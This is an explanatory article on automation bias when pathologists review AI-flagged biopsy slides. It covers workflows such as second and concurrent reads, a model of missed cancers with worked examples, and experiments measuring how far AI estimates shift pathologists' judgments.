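# Automation bias when pathologists review slides flagged by AI

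## How AI is used in reading slides, and who makes the diagnosis

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue and cells. When a patient has a biopsy, a pathologist looks at the sample under a microscope or on a screen, decides whether it contains cancer, and signs the report that other doctors act on. Software can now do part of this work. Some programs mark suspicious places on a scanned slide, and others output a diagnosis, a grade or a risk score. A pathologist usually still reviews the case before the report goes out, and hospitals and regulators commonly rely on that review to catch the software's errors.

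The pathologist's review can fail as a safeguard because people tend to let an automated aid's output replace their own search for evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. How serious this is depends on the comparison. A pathologist may catch many of the software's mistakes, making the pair safer than the software alone, yet do worse on some slides than they would have done without it.

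### From the needle to the screen

The first AI-based pathology product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised through its De Novo procedure, a route for new types of medical device, reads prostate biopsies, according to CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021). To take a biopsy, a urologist pushes a needle into the gland and draws out thin cores of tissue, often 12 to 14. The laboratory fixes the cores, embeds them in paraffin wax, cuts thin sections and stains them with hematoxylin and eosin, the standard pair of dyes.

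The pathologist looks for cancer on the stained slide and grades any that is present. The Gleason score rates how far the glands have lost their normal architecture, and it converts to a Grade Group from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. Doubtful cases need further work, such as deeper cuts into the tissue, antibody stains (immunohistochemistry) or a colleague's opinion. Pathologists report cases that remain doubtful as atypical small acinar proliferation, which means the glands look suspicious but there is too little evidence to diagnose cancer. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how a meeting of specialists then uses the report to choose between treatment and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and delay or avoid radical treatment.

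A whole-slide image is a digital scan of an entire glass slide, typically at 0.25 or 0.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) per pixel. At 0.25 microns, one square centimetre of tissue becomes an image of 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, and a pathologist with a 2,560-by-1,440 monitor would need more than 400 screenfuls to see all of it at full size. A focus of cancer half a millimetre across would fill about one screen. Rather than view everything at full size, pathologists scan at low magnification and zoom in where something looks wrong, so a focus that does not stand out at low magnification may never get a closer look. In its decision summary for that first product, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the FDA expected ordinary practice to give the right diagnosis in the vast majority of biopsies but accepted that pathologists overlook a small focus of carcinoma in a small proportion.

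### What the pathologist sees, and when

Region-flagging AI systems mark places on the slide for the pathologist to examine and leave the diagnosis to them. Diagnosis-assigning systems output a diagnosis, grade, percentage or risk score, whether or not a person then reviews it. When the output appears is a separate choice. The software's share of the decision ranges from prompting a second look at one marked spot to producing a report that no pathologist has checked.

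In a second read, the pathologist records a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate for this use. The software processes the scan in the background while the pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer". The pathologist then activates the output. If the software has classified the slide as suspicious, it marks the single point with the highest computed likelihood of cancer. Otherwise, the viewer displays a message that no area of interest is available. A pathologist who has already found cancer does not need to do anything more. One who has not found cancer but sees a mark is prompted to re-examine the slide, starting from the mark, and may then change the diagnosis. The software does not grade or measure.

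Paige, the manufacturer, also ran the software without a reader on 728 slides, one per patient. Nearly half of the cancer slides held tumours of 0.5 mm or less. According to the results reproduced by Innolitics, the software classified 9 of 311 cancer slides as benign. Only the pathologist's own reading, which in this workflow has already taken place, can catch these errors. The software also flagged 25 of 417 benign slides, mostly because of blur, pen marks and other artefacts, and a look at the marked spot should expose most of these errors. On a further 8 cancer slides, the software classified the slide correctly but marked the wrong place. A pathologist who looks only at the marked spot finds harmless tissue there and may dismiss a correct alarm, so it matters that the instructions call for re-examining the slide and not just the spot.

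A second read can also use a heat map, a colour overlay on the areas likely to contain cancer. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Galen Second Read, from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics. The software runs only on cases that a pathologist has first called benign, and it returns flagged slides with a score and a heat map for another look. It can therefore add alarms, but it cannot lead a pathologist to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis.

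In a concurrent read, the AI output is visible while the pathologist reads the slide for the first time. The last phase of the study by Browning and colleagues, in three English hospitals, used concurrent reads with a version of the Paige software that does more than the one the FDA authorised in 2021. Pathologists could open the output at any point. Besides the crosshair, they could call up overlays for each Gleason pattern and have the software fade out the tissue it had classified as benign. A false alarm is as easy to check here as in a second read. A focus the software missed is harder to catch, because it lies in the faded tissue and the pathologist has not already read the slide without the AI. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to go on examining all the tissue on the slide, which restores the protection against missed foci but takes up some of the time that the fading was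 supposed to save.

The software may also supply a label or a grade for the pathologist to accept or reject. In the English hospitals it proposed a Gleason score and calculated the percentage and length of tumour. Pathologists can regrade the cancer themselves, but grading is partly a matter of judgment. Browning and colleagues put agreement among general pathologists at 0.4 to 0.5 and among prostate specialists at 0.6 to 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A pathologist who would have given a different grade therefore cannot be sure that the software is wrong, and may find it easier to accept its grade. The Paige software also leaves some patterns for the pathologist to recognise by eye. It does not separate cribriform glands (a sieve-like growth pattern) from other tissue of Gleason pattern 4, and it marks intraductal carcinoma,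 which grows inside existing ducts, as suspicious without naming it.

AI can sort slides before anyone reads them. In the mildest form, it only reorders the worklist or sends hard cases to experts, and every slide still gets a full reading. But *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a review article, also describes AI as a first reader that screens out benign biopsies so that pathologists can concentrate on the rest. In one study summarised for the English health service in NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, pathologists would have read only 589 of 1,876 cores under this arrangement, and 14 of the unread cores contained cancer. Breast screening has similar arrangements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, distinguishes AI that only annotates the image, AI that acts as a second reader, and triage that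 decides how many humans, if any, read the image. When AI screens out slides, even a careful pathologist cannot catch a cancer on the excluded ones. A legal article, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, uses the term "partial automation" for systems that take the medical decision and ask for human input only in certain instances, and this term describes sorting that excludes slides better than "assistance" does.

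In unreviewed release, the laboratory reports the software's result without a pathologist examining the slide. Outside pathology, an FDA-approved program already diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal images without immediate input from a clinician. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a proposal on how to pay for such systems, places this program at the autonomous end of its scale. If a biopsy were reported this way, an error could be discovered only after the report had gone out, for instance if the treating doctor found that the result did not fit the patient, or if the laboratory audited a sample of released cases.

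### How far a pathologist can check a risk score

Unlike Paige Prostate, ArteraAI Prostate, from the US company Artera, is intended only for patients already diagnosed with cancer. The FDA (2025) authorised it on 31 July 2025 and created a new class of device for software that estimates these patients' prognosis from digital images. The FDA defines such a device as "not intended to determine a clinical diagnosis". It cleared a sister product, ArteraAI Breast, in May 2026.

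The FDA's decision summary for the prostate product describes the steps. A pathologist must already have found cancer in the biopsy. The pathologist selects the image with the highest Gleason score, and the laboratory uploads it after a check that it is sharp, complete and free of defects. The software returns one category (low, intermediate or high) for the ten-year risk of distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) and another for the ten-year risk of dying of prostate cancer. Patients at low or intermediate risk of metastasis also get an individual estimate of that risk. The pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, approves the report and releases it to the clinician who requested it.

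Both products thus require a pathologist to review or approve the output before it takes effect. A mark on a slide refers to something visible, so the pathologist can zoom in, see whether the glands are malignant, and order a stain if they are ambiguous. With a risk score, the pathologist can check that the software was given the right patient, the right slide, and a usable image with cancer present, and may notice that the score seems inconsistent with the grade. But nobody can tell by looking at a group of glands whether 3 percent or 9 percent is the right figure. Artera trained the software on what later happened to patients, including 1,133 cases of distant metastasis and 931 deaths from prostate cancer.

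Following a single patient over time cannot show whether the score was right either. In the study of 886 patients behind the authorisation, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 3.3 percent in the low category and 28.1 percent in the high one. Even if the scores are accurate, cancer will spread in some low-risk patients and will not spread in most high-risk patients. Only results over a whole group can reveal an error, and the same study contains a possible example. Within the low category, the risk was 9.0 percent for African American patients and 2.9 percent for everyone else, though the first figure is rough because the study had only 72 African American patients. A pathologist approving one such report cannot discover this difference from the slide. Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024), in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, count liability for AI results that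 the pathologist cannot verify among the major ethical and legal concerns.

Grades and percentages fall between the two. The pathologist can see what the software graded or counted, but can check the value only by grading or counting again.

### Automation bias, commission errors and omission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. A pathologist who has worked with a good heat map for a year and gradually stopped checking the tissue it shows as faded is exhibiting automation bias, even on days when nothing goes wrong. Syrnioti and colleagues write that after prolonged use of a tool that performs well, pathologists may focus too much on the highlighted areas and overlook small but crucial features elsewhere in the section.

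A commission error is following an AI output that is wrong. For example, the software marks a blurred patch on a benign slide, and a pathologist who would otherwise have passed the slide reports cancer. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it. For example, the software classifies a slide with a 0.4 mm tumour as not suspicious, and the pathologist looks at it quickly and signs it out as benign. A pathologist who doubts a flag can avoid a commission error by deferring the diagnosis and ordering another stain, which takes time and money but does not misdiagnose anyone. Pathologists who make omission errors usually have no such doubt to prompt further testing.

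Omission errors are hard to attribute to the software, because the same pathologist might have missed the same tumour without it. A second read helps to settle this because the pathologist's unaided diagnosis is already on record. If the pathologist changes a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after wrong AI advice, researchers can count the case as a negative consultation. Syrnioti and colleagues cite a study of prostate biopsies in which this happened in a small number of cases. A concurrent read leaves no unaided diagnosis for comparison, so researchers have to obtain one separately, from the same pathologist on another occasion or from someone else.

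### Three meanings of "independent"

Descriptions of these workflows often call the pathologist's or the software's review "independent". The word has at least three meanings, and a review can be independent in one sense but not the others.

An evaluation is independent if the pathologist judges the slide before seeing the AI output, as in the authorised use of Paige Prostate. Browning and colleagues enforced this in their second-read phase by having pathologists lock their report before opening the output. Even so, the pathologists knew that the output was coming. One of them saw a tiny focus, leaned towards benign and considered ordering an antibody stain, but recorded the case as benign, expecting the software to flag the focus if necessary. The software flagged it, and the final diagnosis was cancer. The case looked like a missed cancer caught by the software, but the pathologist reported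 that expecting an AI read had changed their threshold. Expecting an AI read may also make pathologists more cautious. At one hospital, they reported atypical small acinar proliferation in 9.2 percent of cases during this phase, against about 6 percent before the software was introduced. Browning and colleagues suggest that the pathologists may have been overthinking cases to avoid discrepancies with the software, but say that the increase may also be due to chance.

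Two readers are statistically independent if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a pathologist misses 10 percent of cancer slides and the software misses 5 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss 0.5 percent of cancer slides. If the pathologist also misses every slide that the software misses, that figure rises to 5 percent. Reading the slide before seeing the software's result does not guarantee unrelated errors, because a tiny focus of cancer is hard for anyone to find. The software's training can also increase the overlap in errors. Paige labelled its training slides as cancer or benign according to the pathology reports of a single US institution, so any cancers that those pathologists missed would have been labelled benign.

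"Independent" can also mean being able to check the basis of an AI output oneself. In a concurrent read, pathologists can check a crosshair by looking at the glands it marks, but they never form a view of the slide without it. With ArteraAI Prostate, they diagnose the cancer before any AI output exists, then approve a risk score whose basis they cannot inspect.

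## Theory: when a human check lowers the number of missed cancers

A pathologist and an AI working together can miss a cancer in two ways. Either the AI fails to flag it and the pathologist fails to find it, or the AI flags it and the pathologist dismisses the flag. Adding the two gives the share of cancers that the pair misses:

missed = m × h0 + (1 − m) × h1

Here m is the AI's miss rate, h0 is the chance that the pathologist misses a cancer the AI missed, and h1 is the chance that the pathologist dismisses a correct flag.

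Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) derived this formula for breast screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. Software put prompts on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and a reader decided which women to recall for tests. They first considered a simpler model, in which the reader and the software search separately and the reader then classifies whatever either has found. They rejected it because it assumes that readers detect and classify in distinct steps, which they may not, and that the prompts leave the reader's own search and judgment unchanged, which nobody could be sure of. The formula above needs neither assumption, because h0 and h1 already include any influence of the AI on the reader.

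### A worked example with two baselines

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory receives 1,000 cancers, and the AI misses 2 percent of them. The pathologist dismisses 1 percent of the AI's correct flags but would miss 10 percent of the cancers working alone. The dismissal rate is much lower because many of the cancers missed without AI are small foci that the pathologist never looked at closely, and a flag prompts the pathologist to examine them.

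| h0 | Missed by both | Correct flags dismissed | Total missed per 1,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 100% | 20 | 9.8 | 29.8 |
| AI alone | | | 20 |
| Pathologist alone | | | 100 |

In every row, the pathologist and AI together miss far fewer cancers than the pathologist alone. Even a pathologist who never finds a cancer the AI missed will miss fewer than a third as many as they would unaided, because the AI flags so many of the cancers they would otherwise overlook.

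The comparison with the AI alone is much closer. The pathologist catches some of the 20 cancers that the AI missed but misses 9.8 that it flagged. These numbers are equal when h0 is about 51 percent. Above that, the review increases the number of missed cancers. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that AI had cut its missed cancers by 70 percent even though its pathologists, working with the AI, missed more cancers than the AI would have missed alone.

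The break-even point depends on the AI's miss rate, m. Review reduces missed cancers relative to the AI alone only if h0 is below 1 − h1 × (1 − m) / m. With h1 still at 1 percent, the limit on h0 is 81 percent for an AI that misses 5 percent of cancers, and 1 percent for an AI that misses 1 percent. Strigini and colleagues point out that h1 sets a floor on missed cancers. Even with perfect software, the pair would miss the cancers whose flags the reader dismissed, and only a change in the reader could lower that floor.

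With weak software, the pair can miss more cancers than the pathologist would alone. If the AI missed 15 percent of cancers and the pathologist found none of these, the pair would miss about 159 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with 150 for the AI alone and 100 for the pathologist alone.

### False alarms

The calculation so far counts only missed cancers, but pathologists also reject false alarms. Suppose the invented laboratory also receives 1,000 benign slides, one per patient, and its AI flags 60 of them, about the same rate as in the manufacturer's test of Paige Prostate. If the laboratory released the AI's results without review, 60 healthy patients would get a cancer diagnosis. If a pathologist reviewed the flagged slides and wrongly accepted one false alarm in twenty, that number would fall to three.

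At an h0 of 100 percent, review therefore results in 9.8 more missed cancers but spares 57 patients a false diagnosis. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease. A false diagnosis of prostate cancer can lead to surgery, while some of the missed cancers might have needed only active surveillance.

But at an h0 of 100 percent, the pathologist finds no cancers on the unflagged slides, so the laboratory could get the same result with less work by letting the AI screen those slides out. A pathologist who opens only the flagged slides also misses all 20 cancers that the AI missed, dismisses the same 9.8 correct flags and rejects the same 57 false alarms.

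Rejecting false alarms also affects h1. A pathologist who accepted every flag would never dismiss a correct one, but would also accept every false alarm. Frequent false alarms can make readers too ready to dismiss flags. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a case in which several obviously false prompts surround a correct one. The reader infers that the prompts on this image mean nothing and overlooks the cancer that the software had marked.

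### Shared difficulty

The AI and the pathologist both tend to miss tiny foci, so their errors are related. We therefore can't assume that h0 equals the pathologist's usual miss rate, which would put the example in the top row of the table.

This alone can raise h0 greatly. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cancers are plain and 100 are tiny. An unaided pathologist misses 5 percent of the plain ones (45) and 55 percent of the tiny ones (55), which gives the overall miss rate of 10 percent. The AI misses 2 plain cancers and 18 tiny ones. The same pathologist, still unaided, would be expected to miss 10 of those 20. So h0 is 50 percent, five times the overall miss rate, without any automation bias.

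Automation bias accounts for the misses beyond those caused by shared difficulty. If the same pathologist misses 15 of the 20 when reading with the AI, shared difficulty accounts for ten of the misses and the AI's influence for the other five. The pair then misses 24.8 per 1,000, which is worse than the AI alone. Reading the slide before seeing the AI's output might recover the five, but it would not help with the other ten, which need deeper cuts, an antibody stain, or software that is good at the cancers people find hard.

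Strigini and colleagues worked through a similar example with made-up but realistic figures. Their software missed 7 percent of "easy" cancers and 41 percent of "difficult" ones, and a tenth of all cancers were difficult. The reader and software together missed 18.9 percent of all cancers. A tenfold reduction in the software's misses on easy cancers lowered this only to 18.7 percent, because readers did almost as well on those cases without a correct prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1 percent, even though they were much rarer. A laboratory choosing between two products therefore needs to know which cancers each one misses as well as how many.

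They also warn that a high h0 in trial data does not by itself show that the software influenced readers. Even within a group of cases that looks uniform, some may be easy for both reader and software and others hard for both. Readers would then fail more often where the software failed, even if they ignored it.

### Reduced search and a raised threshold

An experiment has to compare people with and without an aid on the same task to show that the aid changes behaviour. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, did this with a simulated flight. According to Aviation Today (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers flew with a computerised aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The researchers told participants this, and also told them that all the other instruments were completely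 reliable.

Alberdi and colleagues recount that the aid helped when it was right, but many participants followed it when it was wrong, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. The task's difficulty cannot explain this result, because the group without the aid outperformed the group with it. The experiment also differs from pathology in that participants could check the aid against gauges that gave definite readings at a glance, whereas a pathologist who doubts the AI can only look again at the same ambiguous tissue.

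Researchers disagree about why people search less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues cite the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and describe automation bias as blind trust replacing vigilant information seeking. Alberdi and colleagues object to the related word "complacency" because it puts the blame on the user, and argue that much of this behaviour is reasonable.

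Suppose that 300 of 1,000 slides contain cancer, and that the AI misses 2 percent of the cancers and flags 6 percent of the benign slides. It leaves 664 slides unflagged, and only 6 of them contain cancer. That is less than 1 percent, compared with 30 percent of all the slides. A pathologist with a fixed number of hours therefore has good reason to spend more of them on the flagged slides, and may well find more cancers overall by doing so. But the six patients whose cancers the AI missed are worse off, because their slides get less attention than they would have had without it. Alberdi and colleagues raise the same concern about medical aids in general, which can lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group.

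Reduced search is only one of the mechanisms they identify. A reader may also notice something suspicious but dismiss it because the software has not marked it. Or the reader may raise the threshold for calling something suspicious, expecting the software to pick up the borderline cases. An example is the pathologist in the English hospitals who recorded a tiny focus as benign, expecting the AI to flag it if necessary.

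Alberdi and colleagues doubt that second reads, in which the reader commits to a decision before seeing the output, are enough to prevent reduced search. A reader who knows the prompts are coming can still raise their threshold and rely on the prompts for borderline cases. The extra step also takes time, which may itself cut the search short.

### Rare errors

The more reliable an aid is, the less practice its user gets at catching its errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about industrial plants, where automatic systems ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. She cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably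 for a long time, and that requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pathologists could similarly come to sign AI-assisted reports without checking the slides carefully.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and a pathologist's work is less monotonous than watching a control panel because cancers turn up regularly. But cancers that the AI has missed are rare, and they seem even rarer to pathologists than they are. If a pathologist sees 200 cancers a year with the AI from the worked example, the AI misses four. At an h0 of 50 percent, the pathologist catches two of these and doesn't know about the other two, at least until the patients come back. To the pathologist, the AI seems to miss 1 percent of cancers when it really misses 2 percent. If the pathologist comes to rely on it more and catches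 only one of the four, it will seem to miss only 0.5 percent.

Pathologists could cancel out an improvement in the software by relying on it more. Suppose an update halves the AI's miss rate to 1 percent, and pathologists respond by no longer searching unflagged tissue, so that h0 rises from 50 to 100 percent. The pair then misses 19.9 cancers per 1,000, against 19.8 before the update. Strigini and colleagues thought readers could respond this way in breast screening, but pointed out that cancers there are so rare that readers might never notice the improvement and so would not adapt to it. Prostate biopsies contain cancer much more often, which makes adaptation more plausible.

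Skills may decline as well. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand and still drew on that experience, which later generations would not have. Today's pathologists likewise learned to search slides without AI. If their successors get less practice, h0 will rise, and so will the miss rate of the pathologist working alone. The 10 percent in the example may therefore not stay fixed. A hospital that had to switch its AI off after ten years might find that its pathologists missed more cancers than they used to.

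Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, a human monitor has no basis for deciding which ones to accept, however attentive they are. A pathologist approving an AI's estimate of the ten-year risk of metastasis is in this position, but one checking a group of glands that the AI has marked is not.

### Workload and the effort of checking

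Two systematic reviews looked for the same effects in medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, covered several research fields with a focus on healthcare. They found that most studies of clinical decision aids report better performance overall, and that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce. An aid can improve overall performance and still introduce new errors, as the worked example shows.

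Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias also occurred when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis, and the aid's output was hard to verify. They concluded that the bias depends on the mental effort a decision takes. A pathologist reading one slide at a time may therefore be prone to it, although human-factors researchers had mostly linked it to multitasking, as when a pilot flies the aircraft and watches the instruments at once.

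A pathologist can check a flag by looking at one spot, but has to search all the tissue to check that the AI was right to flag nothing. Reliance on the AI seems to be heaviest in this second case, where checking takes the most effort. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on the risks of medical AI, says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift.

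The effect of time pressure is less certain. Rosbach and colleagues report that some earlier experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. In theory, time pressure ought to increase reliance, since hurried people have less attention to spare for checking.

### Why the value of h0 is unknown

There are good theoretical reasons to expect h0 to be higher than the pathologist's usual miss rate. But a laboratory cannot work out from theory whether h0 is 30 or 80 percent, and in the worked example the break-even point lies between those values.

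The published reviews do not fill the gap. Rosbach and colleagues cite Goddard and colleagues as finding that users in several medical specialties accepted negative consultations at rates of 6 to 11 percent. They also cite Lyell and Coiera for a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26 percent. If the same increase applied to the 20 cancers in the example, h0 would rise from 50 to 63 percent and the pair would miss 22.4 cancers per 1,000, slightly more than the AI alone. But the estimate comes from tasks such as interpreting electrocardiograms and administering drugs, and Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had tested statistically whether the bias was greater than in a control group.

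Experiments on slides or X-rays could give a more relevant figure, but researchers usually make the AI wrong far more often than a real product would be so that they can observe enough failures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, discusses a simulated mammography aid that got 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Readers who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Strigini and colleagues raise a similar problem. Cancers were much more common in the trial they studied than in screening, where they make up less than 1 percent of cases, and this may also change how people read.

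A laboratory could try to measure h0 by having someone without access to the AI reread the unflagged slides that its pathologists had called benign. In the invented laboratory, where 30 percent of slides contain cancer, there would be about 2,200 unflagged slides for every 1,000 cancers. The second reader would also overlook some of the hardest cancers, so the result would probably be too low. Even a perfect rereading would find very few missed cancers. If the AI missed 20 cancers and the pathologist also missed 10 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for h0 would run from about 27 to 73 percent.

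## Experiments on how far AI estimates move pathologists' judgments

To measure how far AI moves pathologists' judgments, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 people estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells, rather than look for cancer. The participants judged the same tissue twice, first alone and then with AI. The team published its first results in 2024 and a longer analysis in 2026.

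Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before a laboratory tests the tumour's DNA, and the test results help doctors choose drugs. Each test needs a minimum share of tumour DNA in the sample. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. An estimate that is too low usually does less harm. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely. Judging by eye is difficult partly because the percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover. Inflammatory cells are much smaller than the cells most tumours arise from, so tissue that looks half tumour may be far less than half tumour by cell count.

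### The set-up

Twenty-eight of the 31 people who finished the first round also finished the second. They were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants worked online on 20 image patches, small areas cut from scans of breast and bowel cancer. Some patches came from Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), who had studied a computer aid for the same task among Swiss pathologists.

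Two weeks after estimating the percentages alone, the participants saw the same patches again with an AI estimate beside each one. In both rounds, they assessed half of the patches under a 10-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still enter an answer.

The AI was a working program that Rosbach and colleagues had trained on one of their three image collections. It detected cells very accurately on about half of the patches and made many errors on the others, which differed from its training images. Besides the percentage, participants saw one cell the program had classified as a tumour cell and one it had classified as normal. They could also switch on coloured dots marking every detected cell, which let them check the estimate by seeing whether the dots were on the right cells.

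The system in this experiment assigned a diagnosis, and participants saw its output while they read the image, having recorded their unaided judgment on an earlier occasion. They could see the whole patch and did not need to search it. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a wrong estimate, but it provides little evidence of how often they would overlook a small cancer in an unflagged part of a whole-slide image.

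### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure the influence of advice by how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist working alone estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a patch are tumour cells, when the true figure is 30 percent. The AI estimates 15 percent, and after seeing this the pathologist settles on 20. The pathologist has moved 20 of the 25 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 means the pathologist didn't move, 1 means they adopted the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

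Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the pathologist moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the AI's number. In the example, this is again 0.8, from 20 / (20 + 5). The two formulas give different results when the pathologist moves away from the AI's number. If the pathologist had gone from 40 up to 50, the original formula would give −0.4 and the variant would give 0.22, so moving away from the AI's number can count as reliance under the variant.

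The average on this variant was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's first estimate, weighted 0.55, and the AI's estimate, weighted 0.44. For comparison, they cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54 percent of the way towards an algorithm's assessment of cancer risk.

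Moving halfway towards advice is often sensible. If two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average will usually be closer to the truth than either alone. In this experiment, the AI's number was closer to the truth than the participant's unaided estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234.

### Average error and the 25 percent line

The participants' estimates were more accurate on average with AI. The mean error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with one. But everyone used the AI in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from having done the task before.

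A smaller average error does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, a common method. In the example above, the pathologist's estimates of 40 and 20 are both 10 points from the correct value of 30, but the first correctly puts the sample above the minimum and the second wrongly puts it below. The change therefore counts as a negative consultation.

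In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants crossed to the AI's side of the line that determines whether the laboratory runs the test. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38. This difference could be due to chance, but the switches don't show the improvement seen in the average error. A change from 80 to 70 percent, when the truth is 60, lowers the average error without affecting whether the laboratory runs the test, while a change of a few points near the line can affect that decision.

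### What the 7 percent figure measures

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, which is the 38 negative consultations divided by all 560 estimates. Those estimates include cases in which the expert had first been wrong, and cases in which the AI was right, where a negative consultation is impossible by definition. The rate is therefore not the chance that a pathologist gives up a correct answer, although other writers have taken it for that. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, tells pathologists that this happened in 7 of every 100 cases in which the expert had first been right.

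The rate at which wrong advice overturns a correct judgment is the 38 negative consultations divided by the number of times the AI was on the wrong side of the line and the participant had been on the right side. Rosbach and colleagues do not report that number, but they have published the participants' answers, from which it can be calculated. All 28 participants saw the same AI estimate for a given patch, so each patch could produce at most 28 negative consultations, and the AI must have been on the wrong side for at least two patches.

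The table shows what the rate would be if participants working alone had been on the correct side 80 percent of the time, an assumed figure.

| Patches with the AI on the wrong side | Cases with the AI wrong and the participant first right | Share overturned (38 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 67 | 57% |
| 5 of 20 | 112 | 34% |
| 10 of 20 | 224 | 17% |

The true rate is therefore higher than 7 percent, possibly several times higher. The 7 percent also combines how often this particular AI was wrong with how pathologists responded to its errors, so a laboratory cannot apply the figure to its own software. A more accurate program would lead to fewer negative consultations per 100 estimates, even if pathologists were just as likely to follow each wrong estimate.

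In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed the same lung tissue cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. When they read the same cases without AI, the pathologists were right in 12 of the 93 and wrong in 81.

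The 12 reversals are 0.2 percent of all assisted readings and 10 percent of the readings in which the AI was wrong. The rate is higher still when the AI was wrong and the pathologist's initial judgment was correct. There were at most 39 such readings, made up of the 12 reversals and some or all of the 27 readings that did not match the AI. Pathologists therefore abandoned at least 31 percent of their correct judgments after wrong AI advice, though the percentage is imprecise with so few cases.

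In the lung results, the pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong, so they failed to correct 78 percent of its errors. This rate resembles h0 in the theory of missed cancers, but it covers several diagnostic tasks, not only whether cancer is present. Most of these failures seem to come from cases that were hard for both the AI and the pathologists, because the pathologists had got at least 81 of the 120 readings wrong by themselves. An independent first reading would not have corrected those 81.

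### How much would have changed without AI

Pathologists do not always give the same answer twice. Someone who estimates 32 percent on a patch one day might well estimate 22 percent two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was 20 percent and the truth was 28, Rosbach and colleagues would count this as a negative consultation, even if the pathologist had ignored the AI. They had no group that estimated the patches a second time without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections would have happened anyway.

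Inconsistency also inflates the measures of reliance. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40 percent and then ignores an AI estimate of 30 percent. If the pathologist's second estimate is equally likely to be 30 or 50, the original weight of advice is 1 for 30 and −1 for 50, which averages 0. The variant used in the experiment gives 1 and 0.33, which averages 0.67. An average of 0.51 therefore doesn't show by itself that the AI accounted for half of the final judgment.

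The statistical model can also give weight to an AI estimate that the pathologist never saw. If a pathologist's first estimate is too high by chance, a fresh estimate will probably be lower and closer to the truth, and so usually closer to any reasonably accurate AI estimate. If the two human estimates and the AI's all had unrelated errors of similar size, and those errors were small compared with the differences between patches, the model would give weights of about 0.5 each to the first estimate and the unseen AI estimate. In practice, people tend to repeat their own errors on the same image, which would give the unseen AI estimate a lower weight. The weight of 0.44 that Rosbach and colleagues found therefore probably reflects some real influence, but it is hard to say how much.

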